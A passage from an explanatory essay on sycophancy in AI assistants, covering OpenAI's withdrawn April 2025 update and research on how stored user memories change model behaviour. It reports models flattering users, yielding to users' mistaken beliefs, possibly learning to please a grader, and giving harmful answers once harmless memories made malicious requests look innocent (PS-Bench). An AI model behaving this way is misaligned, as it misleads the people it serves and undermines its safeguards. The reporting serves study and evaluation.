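OpenAI launched the update because it had good scores, even though some of its experts disliked how it felt. The company later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests and the trial over the experts. OpenAI knew about the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it, so the good scores couldn't rule it out. The decision is easier to understand if the experts' objection was only a vague feeling, since staff must often dislike changes that turn out well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add a commercial reason. By then, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company, and four employees told them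 that users in the trial were more likely to return each day to the version OpenAI chose.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has published

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was staff judgement. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations. In its first statement, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in training and to offer users more control over ChatGPT's personality.

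The clearest follow-up to the update has been in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts that could provoke it, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If a similar grader produced the test results, GPT-5 could have learned to please the grader much as GPT-4o learned to please users. The figures are also averages, so they don't show whether the remaining sycophancy affects mainly a few people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, added tests for emotional reliance.

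OpenAI has also developed a way to look for problems that its existing tests don't cover. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that real users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then estimate how often the new model misbehaves. Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, who led the 2024 experiments on simulated users, co-wrote the paper.

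For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual tests, built from difficult prompts, were right in 7 of 13. In its largest error for GPT-5.4, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Replaying real conversations should include susceptible users in roughly their true proportions, which the public sycophancy tests did not. An overall rate would still hide how the model responds to these users unless the graders also compared different kinds of conversation. The method also generates only one new reply, so it can't show how months of agreement affect someone.

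OpenAI has kept its promise about announcements less consistently. Its release notes for a voice update in June 2025 listed occasional drops in audio quality as a known limitation. A day earlier, OpenAI had announced it was withdrawing a version of another model, o4-mini, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. That version had been in use for almost a week, but OpenAI had not included its launch in the release notes. The entries for updates to ChatGPT's quick-answer models on 10 February and 16 March 2026 describe only improvements.

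On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent on answers at two settings and, by mistake, at the "Extended" setting meant for harder questions. It corrected the mistake on 4 February and explained the change in a release notes entry with that date. For more than three weeks before then, people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it, with no explanation in the release notes.

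Some vagueness may be hard to avoid. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote in the same notes that it would like to tell users exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that how to measure and communicate this was still a research problem. This difficulty better explains why a notice would be vague than why OpenAI would publish none. The promise to block launches is harder for outsiders to check, because OpenAI doesn't publish release notes for updates it never releases.

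### Feedback as cause and as warning

User feedback both contributed to this failure and exposed it. Ratings pushed the model towards flattery during training, and approval in the user trial persuaded OpenAI to launch it. Users then noticed within hours what the tests had missed, and OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it find subtle problems.

A thumbs-up rates one answer, while the complaints described a pattern across many answers and explained what was wrong with it. A user may give the first compliment a thumbs-up and be irritated by the twentieth. In its first statement, OpenAI similarly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

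Measuring satisfaction over a longer period might help, depending on what the developer counts. People in the trial came back more often to the flattering version, so a model trained to increase return visits could have had the same fault. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single positive reaction. A developer could then see which behaviour a model was exploiting and penalise the model for doing so, though someone would still have to decide which behaviours were good for the user.

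Complaints worked quickly in April because ChatGPT was flattering almost everyone, including people who found it absurd. If it had behaved like the model in the 2024 experiments, 98% of users would have seen nothing wrong and the other 2% would have been pleased. The people a flattering assistant misleads are also unlikely to be its loudest critics.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored after withdrawing the update was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often such crises happen or how much flattery contributed. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress at the time, and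 user ratings would have been a poor way to find them.

Later complaints went in the opposite direction from those in April. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users found it cold and complained that their rapport was gone. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. It also let people choose among personalities, which makes that part of ChatGPT adaptable. A user who picks a friendly personality knows why the assistant sounds friendly but may not know whether it has also become less honest.

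After GPT-5's release, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But a trial with 1,000 users would include, on average, fewer than one person from the first group and one or two from the second.

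## Assistants that remember the user

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 gave every ChatGPT user the same new model. Memory changes the model's input but not its weights, so the assistant changes for one user at a time.

### From one conversation to the next

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to polish an email in which she mentions her peanut allergy. A language model reads the conversation and extracts a short note, such as "User is allergic to peanuts". The software stores this note as text outside the model, sometimes in a database that links it to other notes. When she starts a new conversation, the software either retrieves all her notes or selects some of them. One common method converts each note and her new question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the notes whose numbers are most similar to the question's. The software then adds the notes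 to the prompt, usually as a list. The model's full input is

standing instructions + notes about the user + question

When an assistant remembers its users, two people who type the same question send the model different inputs. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the diver's camera, housing and flashes and recommends a particular trigger.

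ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as "remember". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on many chats at once, and this process has played a larger part since a 2026 upgrade. It also revises memories as time passes, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. This keeps answers current, but users see the change only if they check. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the assistant can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, and that it looks for personal context only when doing so is likely to improve a response. Users therefore can't assume that every answer takes their memories into account.

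Users can list and delete saved memories one by one, but the software creates most of them without being asked. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Only 4% followed a message containing a word like "remember" or "store", although this search may have missed requests phrased in other ways. About half recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure, and 35% of the 80 participants had health information stored. Most of the memories (84%) were directly grounded in what the user had said. Later experiments showed that an assistant can still go wrong when its memories are accurate.

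Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers and, under some replies, a list of sources. OpenAI cautions that these may not show everything that shaped an answer. A competitor's software may also have written some of what an assistant remembers about a user. In March 2026, Google launched a tool for moving memories from other assistants into its own, Gemini, as Gaertner (2026) describes in *A Durable Synthesis of You*.

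### Two weeks of real conversations

In 2025 OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini, averaging 90 questions each.

The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, each ending with a question like "Was I wrong?" They had adapted the dilemmas from Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by readers to be in the wrong. A reply counted as agreement sycophancy if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no context, with a student's real conversations, and with a memory profile that a model had distilled from those conversations. The table gives changes in percentage points, and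 its last column is the rate without context plus the change with a profile.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile | Approximate rate with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 | 69% |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant | 41% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant | 61% |
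| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 | 89% |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile contained less information, so the facts alone can't explain the difference. It came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which the researchers suspect mattered more than the facts. Even unrelated conversations, which said nothing about the user, raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

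Jain and colleagues also measured perspective sycophancy, meaning that a model excessively mirrors a user's viewpoint. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each suggested policies on political topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversations as context. The students rated how closely each answer matched their views on a four-point scale. Adding the conversations made no reliable difference by itself. Unlike flattery, which required no knowledge of the user, political mirroring occurred only when the model could infer a student's views. When its inference was very accurate, answers moved towards those views by about a quarter to half a point.

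Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial assistants, because developers don't offer them through the interface researchers use to run models. They built a simple imitation instead, so a commercial system might do better or worse. The students in their study had used the chatbot for only two weeks, and the researchers expect stronger mirroring over longer periods.

### Memories in the wrong place

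A memory may be true and still not belong in an answer. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 invented cases, each pairing a question with 4 to 16 memories. In 200 cases, the test was whether a model would bring memories from one part of a person's life into an answer about another, such as mentioning struggles at school in an answer about a headache. Another 200 tested whether a stored belief or trait would sway an answer that should have been objective. The last 100 needed a memory to answer well, so a model could not get a good overall score by ignoring memories.

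| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Failure to use helpful memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 98% | 16.5% |

These rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use, because the researchers used a search procedure that tried candidate cases on several models and refined the ones that caused failures. They also asked each leakage and sycophancy question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. A model that gives a bad answer 40% of the time, independently each time, would have a reported failure rate of 1 − 0.6³ = 78%.

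When the researchers randomly swapped memories between cases, leakage fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so the particular memories caused most of it. Turning memory off also reduced sycophancy substantially. Models that made good use of helpful memories were not consistently worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did well at both, while GPT-4o leaked little partly because it rarely used memories.

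### What the notes leave out

If a user states a misconception and the assistant corrects it, a note about the conversation may preserve only the misconception. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested for this with a benchmark called MIST. For each of 598 multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and moral judgement, they generated a conversation in which a simulated user expressed a plausible mistake. A model then answered the question after reading either the full conversation or notes made from it by one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep). They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2.

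| What the model read | Science and medicine | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 94.8% without context to 55.7% with Mem0, where guessing would give about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was even more resistant to the full conversation, switching only 1.6% of the time, but it switched 40.2% of the time with Mem0. The questions came from a collection that left out controversial norms, so they were not matters of taste.

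The main cause seems to be the extraction step. When the simulated assistant criticised the user's mistake instead of supporting it, switching after the full conversation fell from 15.5% to 5.3% on the moral questions. With Mem0 it barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%, because Mem0's notes mostly recorded what the user had said. When the user also accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, but a user who agrees without saying so gives Mem0 no acceptance to record.

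How a prompt presents a conversation also affects how much the conversation influences the model, as Jain and colleagues suspected. When Bensal and colleagues put the complete conversation into the kind of prompt that memory systems use, which introduces it as memories, models switched to the wrong moral answer 21.4% of the time, compared with 12.6% when the prompt contained little besides the same conversation.

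GPT 5.1 did not become more sycophantic with a memory profile in Jain and colleagues' study, but its successor did badly on MIST. The difference is probably due more to the tests than to the models. MIST gives the model a user's mistaken belief about the question it has to answer, whereas the student profiles in the other study seldom had anything to do with the dilemma. MIST may therefore exaggerate the risk for a typical question, but it shows what can happen when a user returns to a subject she has misunderstood.

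### Harmless memories and harmful requests

Personal context can also make a dangerous request look innocent. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* describes an invented user, Audrey, whose assistant remembered that she liked hiking. The assistant mistook a malicious request for a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions, while the same model without memories refused.

The researchers' benchmark, PS-Bench, compares models with and without memory on the same harmful requests. They combined five models with five memory systems, using harmless conversation histories for ten invented people. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests without memory and 24.5–29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 9% to 21.4–30.9%. The smallest increase in any combination was from 23.1% to 26.8%, for GPT-4o-mini.

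Memories did the most harm when they matched the subject of the request. When the researchers added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money worries or illness, harmful answers increased mainly in the related categories. In a small model, Qwen3-8B, they also found that the internal activity for harmful requests was more like that for ordinary ones when the input also included the user's memories. This supports the idea that the model was misjudging people's intentions.

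The risk also differed between users. In a harder version of the test, the researchers phrased each harmful request as that particular person might put it. The rate rose most for Deborah, who had lost family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and was lowest for Evan, who mostly talked about his daily routine. The test used only ten invented people, so this result is suggestive at best, but if real assistants behave the same way, the people who confide in them most are at the greatest risk.

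### What memory adds

A user's influence can correct a model's mistakes as well as spread them. In MIST, when the simulated user had been right, models given notes from Mem0 or MemOS corrected about 87% of their earlier wrong answers to moral questions, compared with 72% for models that read the full conversation. These figures are uncertain by around ten percentage points. On science and medicine questions, models corrected roughly 40% of their wrong answers with either the notes or the full conversation.

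OpenAI's tests also show ChatGPT's memory improving. Between the 2025 and 2026 versions, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as circumstances changed from 52.2% to 75.1%, according to Windows Report.

An assistant that can recall a fact about the user doesn't always act on it. Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences and personal facts. They asked each system directly whether it knew each item, then separately gave it a task where the item should have mattered. GPT-4o-mini acted on only 16.3% of what it could recall when given the whole conversation history, and on 54.6% when using the memory system Mem0. Even the best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted on only about two-thirds of what it could recall.

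This makes an assistant hard for its user to predict. The woman with the peanut allergy could see the allergy listed on her memory page, and the assistant could answer correctly when she asked about it, yet still give her a recipe for pad thai with crushed peanuts. Systems were worst at acting on facts about health and therapy, where such failures can do the most damage.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found that when an assistant could use memories of the user, people did not consistently prefer the more personalised answer. AI judges given the same memories predicted people's choices little better than always guessing the more common choice, so developers can't rely on these judges to decide when personalisation helps.

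### Limiting the harm

Developers can tell the model to use memories sparingly, filter the ones it receives, arrange them differently or change how the software records them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the first three on seven models with the PersistBench cases. The studies behind MIST and PS-Bench tried other remedies. The table's scores for useful memory come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a benchmark.

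| Remedy | Benchmark | Harm | Useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore memories unless clearly needed | PersistBench | Leakage 56.2% → 28.1% | Failures 23.3% → 31.6% |
| Include only memories similar to the question | PersistBench | Leakage 56.2% → 24.4% | Failures 23.3% → 71.3% |
| Group memories by topic | PersistBench | Leakage 56.2% → about 47% | Failures 23.3% → 20.7% |
| Warn that memories may be mistaken | MIST, moral questions with Mem0 | Sycophancy 41.0% → 26.5% | Recall accuracy 73.6% → 72.6% |
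| Make notes from the assistant's replies too | MIST, moral questions with Mem0 | Sycophancy 41.0% → 20.3% | Recall accuracy 73.6% → 75.2% |
| Summarise the conversation instead of extracting notes | MIST, moral questions | Sycophancy 41.0% → 12.8% | Recall accuracy 73.6% → 75.7% |
| Remind the model not to let memories excuse harmful requests | PS-Bench, GPT-4o-mini with MemOS | Harmful answers 28.7% → 19.6% | Personalisation score 44.2 → 44.9 |

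Grouping is the least drastic of the PersistBench remedies. A model sorts the memories under headings such as health, work and family, adding a heading if none fits, and the assistant then reads the same facts in a different layout. Grouping helped modestly and had no side effects on average. It should help less with a memory that belongs under two headings. No user in these tests had more than 16 memories, while a long-term user may have hundreds.

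None of this reduced sycophancy much on PersistBench, where the rate stayed at about 95% with grouped memories. Pulipaka and colleagues lowered the rate from 88% to 14% in their own tests with a very strict similarity filter, but the models then failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, which is close to turning memory off.

The MIST remedies worked better because they addressed a specific fault in the notes. Summaries preserved the assistant's side of the conversation, including its corrections. They would help less with a belief that nobody had challenged, which may be why remedies that only rearrange or filter memories struggle with PersistBench. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend their fixes as they stand, because the summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new, and notes made from the assistant's replies often merged a correction with the user's mistake, as if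 the user had held both views.

The reminder used in PS-Bench tells the assistant to look for memories that might make a request seem legitimate, and then not to use them to justify the request. With the memory system MemOS, the reminder made GPT-4o-mini safer than it was without memory. With another memory system, A-Mem, it reduced harmful answers from 29.7% to 24.1% but also lowered the personalisation score from 30.0 to 24.4. A developer would have to measure the effects on both safety and personalisation in its own system.

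Later benchmarks score harm and usefulness together. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant ignores, limits, updates or uses a memory when it should, and *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026) uses that benchmark to evaluate controls on which memories enter the prompt and how they are presented.

### Testing an assistant with an empty memory

Safety tests usually start from a blank account, so they don't measure how an assistant behaves with long-term users. Adding memory can change which model looks safest. In Jain and colleagues' study of five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least sycophantic without context but only the fourth least sycophantic with memory profiles. In PS-Bench, testing GPT-4o without memory would have missed up to half of its harmful answers.

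An assistant with memory is harder to test because its memory could contain so many different things. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions three times each, giving 3,000 answers to check. She identifies ten facts about the user that might matter, such as whether the user has money worries, is ill or claims medical expertise. If each fact can be present or absent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible profiles, and testing them all would mean checking more than three million answers. The test still wouldn't cover different wordings of each fact, and she would have to repeat it after every change to the model or the memory system.

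She can learn something useful without testing every profile. Six profiles, carefully chosen, can include every combination of any two of the ten facts, which reduces the total to 18,000 answers. This could catch a model that becomes unsafe when a user is both ill and short of money. It could miss a problem that appears only when three facts are combined, and it wouldn't test facts she hadn't thought to list, such as the colour preference that triggered harmful behaviour in the 2024 experiments on simulated users.

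An outside evaluator also needs access to the real memory system, which Jain and colleagues did not have. A developer has this access and could test on a sample of real profiles if users agreed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating memory as a separate safety boundary, with its own tests for problems such as outdated memories and information an attacker has planted. It warns that a passing remark, once stored, can become "silently authoritative" in later conversations.

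OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced their models from these studies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the exact rates no longer describe their latest products. But *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 and a Claude Fable model, and found that memories of harmless work could still lead agents to behave unsafely on later tasks.

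Users can make a small version of the comparison themselves. ChatGPT offers an unpersonalised temporary chat, which ignores existing memories except for limited safety purposes. A user who wonders whether the assistant is agreeing with her because of what it remembers can ask the same question there. One pair of answers is weak evidence, because a model can give different answers to the same question. She also has little reason to suspect a problem and run this check when the answer agrees with what she already believes.

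## What people notice when an assistant adapts to them

Researchers studying whether people notice when an assistant adapts to them need to measure separately how much in control users feel, how much they trust the assistant, and whether they catch its mistakes. A change that increases trust may not improve the other two.

### Assistants that share the user's opinions

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 British adults each discuss a debatable topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich, with a GPT-5 chatbot for three to five minutes. The researchers first measured each person's opinion on the topic and how extroverted they were. They then instructed the chatbot, at random, to argue for or against the motion and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert, so it matched some participants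 and not others. Participants learned about these instructions only at the end.

People rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as somewhat more trustworthy, competent, warm and satisfying. When the match in opinion improved by one standard deviation, trust rose by about 0.22 standard deviations and perceived competence by 0.19. A match in personality had slightly negative effects, close to zero. Introverts and extroverts rated the extroverted chatbot about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted one less than extroverts did, perhaps because a reserved partner left introverts to keep the conversation going.

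People were also poor judges of which chatbot had influenced them. They rated the one that agreed with them as more persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of that difference may be a statistical effect, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without a conversation in between. This effect can't explain the average shift of about 0.2 points on a five-point scale towards whichever side the chatbot argued, because the researchers assigned the sides at random.

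The chatbot in this experiment held one position throughout and learned nothing about its user. The results therefore show how people respond to a chatbot whose position matches their own, but not whether they would notice an assistant gradually moving towards their views over several months. Eder and colleagues caution that preferences could differ in longer or repeated use.

### Assistants that take the user's side

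Agreement matters more when someone is deciding whether to apologise. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they were the writer of a Reddit post about a conflict in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the other users. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot in eight rounds of live conversation. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones.

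| | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

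People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, participants also trusted the assistant 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. A developer that trained on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise, much as OpenAI did with its April 2025 update.

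Participants showed little sign of noticing the flattery. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same study, many described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" or "fair", about as often as people who had talked to the critical assistant described theirs that way. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so readers had less information with which to question the replies.

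The live chat is weaker evidence of bad judgement than the imagined conflicts because nobody outside the experiment had judged the real conflicts, whereas Reddit users had judged the imagined ones. The researchers had also deliberately asked about ambiguous disputes. According to the preprint, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some people who became more willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The live experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can change how people see their own behaviour, but not how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and report that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval.

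### Assistants that know how the user works

An assistant can also adapt to the way someone works without taking their side. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025), 331 people wrote a marketing campaign for an invented company selling lab-grown meat. They first completed tests of personality, reasoning and creativity, and talked to an AI interviewer about their experience and working style. The researchers then randomly assigned each person an assistant that had a full profile based on this information, a partial profile, or no profile.

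People with the fully personalised assistant produced campaigns that scored about 0.6 points higher on what appears to be a ten-point scale. A language model scored them, but its scores correlated well (0.72) with those of 200 human experts who didn't know which assistant each writer had used. The advantage disappeared when the researchers had the campaigns scored against criteria for an unrelated task, which suggests that the model was not simply rewarding polished writing.

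Personalisation also raised people's trust and confidence in the assistant, but Kelley and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how critically people appraised its replies or how often they questioned or disagreed with it. Trust did not explain the better campaigns, which the researchers attributed mainly to better attention and reasoning in the conversation.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that personalisation leaves critical thinking intact. The estimated change in critical appraisal was negative (−0.16, p = 0.08), and with little more than 100 people per group, the data are compatible with either no loss or one about twice as large. Kelley and colleagues also say that the session was too short to support claims about long-term effects, and that prolonged use might weaken people's independent judgement. Their participants had experience in marketing, design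 or product work, so they may have been better than most people at judging the assistant's suggestions.

The experiment also shows that people are poor at telling whether an assistant is personalised. About 90% of those with a full or partial profile said the assistant seemed tailored to their preferences, but so did 72.4% of those whose assistant had no profile. At these rates, if 100 users had a personalised assistant and 100 did not, about 90 of the first group and 72 of the second would call theirs tailored, so a user who said this would be right only slightly more than half the time. The people without a profile had some reason to think so, because they had just answered many questions about themselves and any chatbot responds to what its user types. Even so, only 7.6% of that assistant's replies contained a detectable sign of personalisation, compared with 34% for the personalised one.

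### Trust went up each time

None of the three studies measured all three outcomes.

| Study | Feeling in control | Trust | Catching mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eder and colleagues | Not reported | Higher when opinions matched | Not measured |
| Cheng and colleagues | Not reported | Higher with the sycophantic assistant | Not measured directly; in imagined conflicts, people moved away from Reddit's verdict |
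| Kelley and colleagues | Not reported | Higher with the personalised assistant | Not measured directly; no significant change in critical appraisal |

Trust rose both when the assistant helped people do better work and when it talked them out of apologising. A developer that sees trust increase after adding personalisation therefore can't tell which kind of assistant it has built, and neither can a user who knows only that the assistant seems good.

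The studies don't show that agreement and useful personalisation always occur separately. An assistant that knows a user's profession may explain things better and also defer to her more. Kelley and colleagues didn't instruct their assistant to agree with users, and marketing offers fewer occasions for flattery than a quarrel with a friend does. To test whether personalisation affects how well users spot mistakes, researchers could plant the same errors in answers from a personalised assistant and a generic one, then count how many each group of users catches.

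### What users can see and change

Users of the main assistants have more control over memory than Office 2000 users had over their menus, because they can correct a single inference. The table compares ChatGPT with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's help pages, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* and Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. Some of ChatGPT's controls depend on the user's plan and region.

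| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing memories | A summary that may omit details, or an older list of individual memories | Short files arranged by topic |
| Correcting them | Edit the summary or a saved memory | Edit the file |
| Deleting them | Delete the memory and every chat, file or other source that contains the information | Delete the file, or reset memory to erase everything |
| Stopping for a while | Turn memory off | Pause memory |
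| Sensitive topics | May appear in memory if the user mentions them | Left out unless the user switches them on; Claude then shows a notification each time it saves one |

Similar memory settings can work differently in different assistants. Suppose a man turns off ChatGPT's memory, asks about a lump he has found, and turns memory back on a week later. ChatGPT may then create memories from any chats still in his history, including that one. Anthropic says that if he had paused Claude's memory instead, the conversation would stay out of it. In ChatGPT he could have used a temporary chat, which creates no memories unless he saves the chat, but he would have had to choose that option before he started.

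ChatGPT also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but doesn't delete the source. The man might stop seeing his health scare mentioned in ChatGPT's answers without knowing whether it still affected them. An option like this could increase his sense of control while making the adaptation harder to notice.

Claude's memory controls have gaps too. Claude generates memories for all users unless they turn the feature off, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) reports that Claude has shared its memory between ordinary chats and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks, since August 2026, and that users can't turn memory off only in Cowork.

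With both assistants, users control the notes more directly than the answers. These controls can help a user fix a bad answer only if she notices that it is bad and suspects that a memory caused it. As with the buttons on recommendation feeds, users may not know when to use them.

### Memories that nobody asked for

Users also can't correct a memory they don't know exists. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that only 4.6% followed a message in which the user appeared to ask for a memory to be saved. Dash and colleagues found a similar share, 4%, in a smaller sample of 80 mostly American and European users, only 25 of whom had ever made such a request.

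Both audits used keywords to identify requests, though Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings and included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. Keyword searches can miss requests, so the true share of requested memories is probably somewhat higher. OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT might save useful details on its own, so saving a memory without a request did not necessarily break the rules. But OpenAI also told users that they controlled what ChatGPT remembered, and for most entries they could use that control only after ChatGPT had saved them.

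Zaman and Hoque classified 41% of the entries as containing health information. This overstates how much was medical, because most of those entries fell into a category for details such as age, gender or occupation, and 82% of all entries received the lowest score for privacy risk. More troubling, some of their examples, which they altered to protect people's identities, recorded a temporary complaint as a lasting trait, such as a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". A user who had recovered would have no reason to look for that note, and the assistant could still treat her as ill in later answers.

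A stated policy is not enough to show what an assistant saves. OpenAI's documentation indicated that ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive details unless asked, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories ChatGPT had saved for about a third of their participants. Claude's policy of leaving out sensitive topics may work better, and an audit of memories donated by Claude users could test whether it does.

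Both audits cover ChatGPT's older memory system. With OpenAI's newer background process, memories that users asked for probably make up an even smaller share of the total, and an auditor would find it harder to trace a memory to one message.

### Would a notice help?

ChatGPT has sometimes displayed "memory updated" when it saved something, but in Zaman and Hoque's tests it also saved some things without showing the notice. Even when the notice appears, it comes too early to help a user judge an answer she receives months later.

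Notices attached to the answer come at a better time. OpenAI introduced one, called Sources, with GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. It can list the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to a reply, and users can sometimes mark one as not relevant. The list may be incomplete, so a user who sees no sources can't conclude that the answer would have been the same for everyone.

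None of the experiments above tested whether such a notice helps people catch mistakes. The closest evidence comes from the second imagined-conflict experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which told some participants that an AI had written the reply and others that a person had, although an AI had written all of them. People who thought they were reading an AI's advice trusted it less and rated it lower, but the sycophantic reply affected their judgement about as much as it did other participants'.

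A notice about memory could work better than a label like "An AI wrote this", which applies equally to good and bad advice, because it gives the reader something specific to check. A user who sees "This answer used your chat about your divorce" might ask whether the divorce has anything to do with her question. In the same experiment, sycophantic replies had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so a notice that made an answer look less impartial might weaken that effect. This is speculative, because the researchers measured how objective people thought the adviser was but did not vary it.

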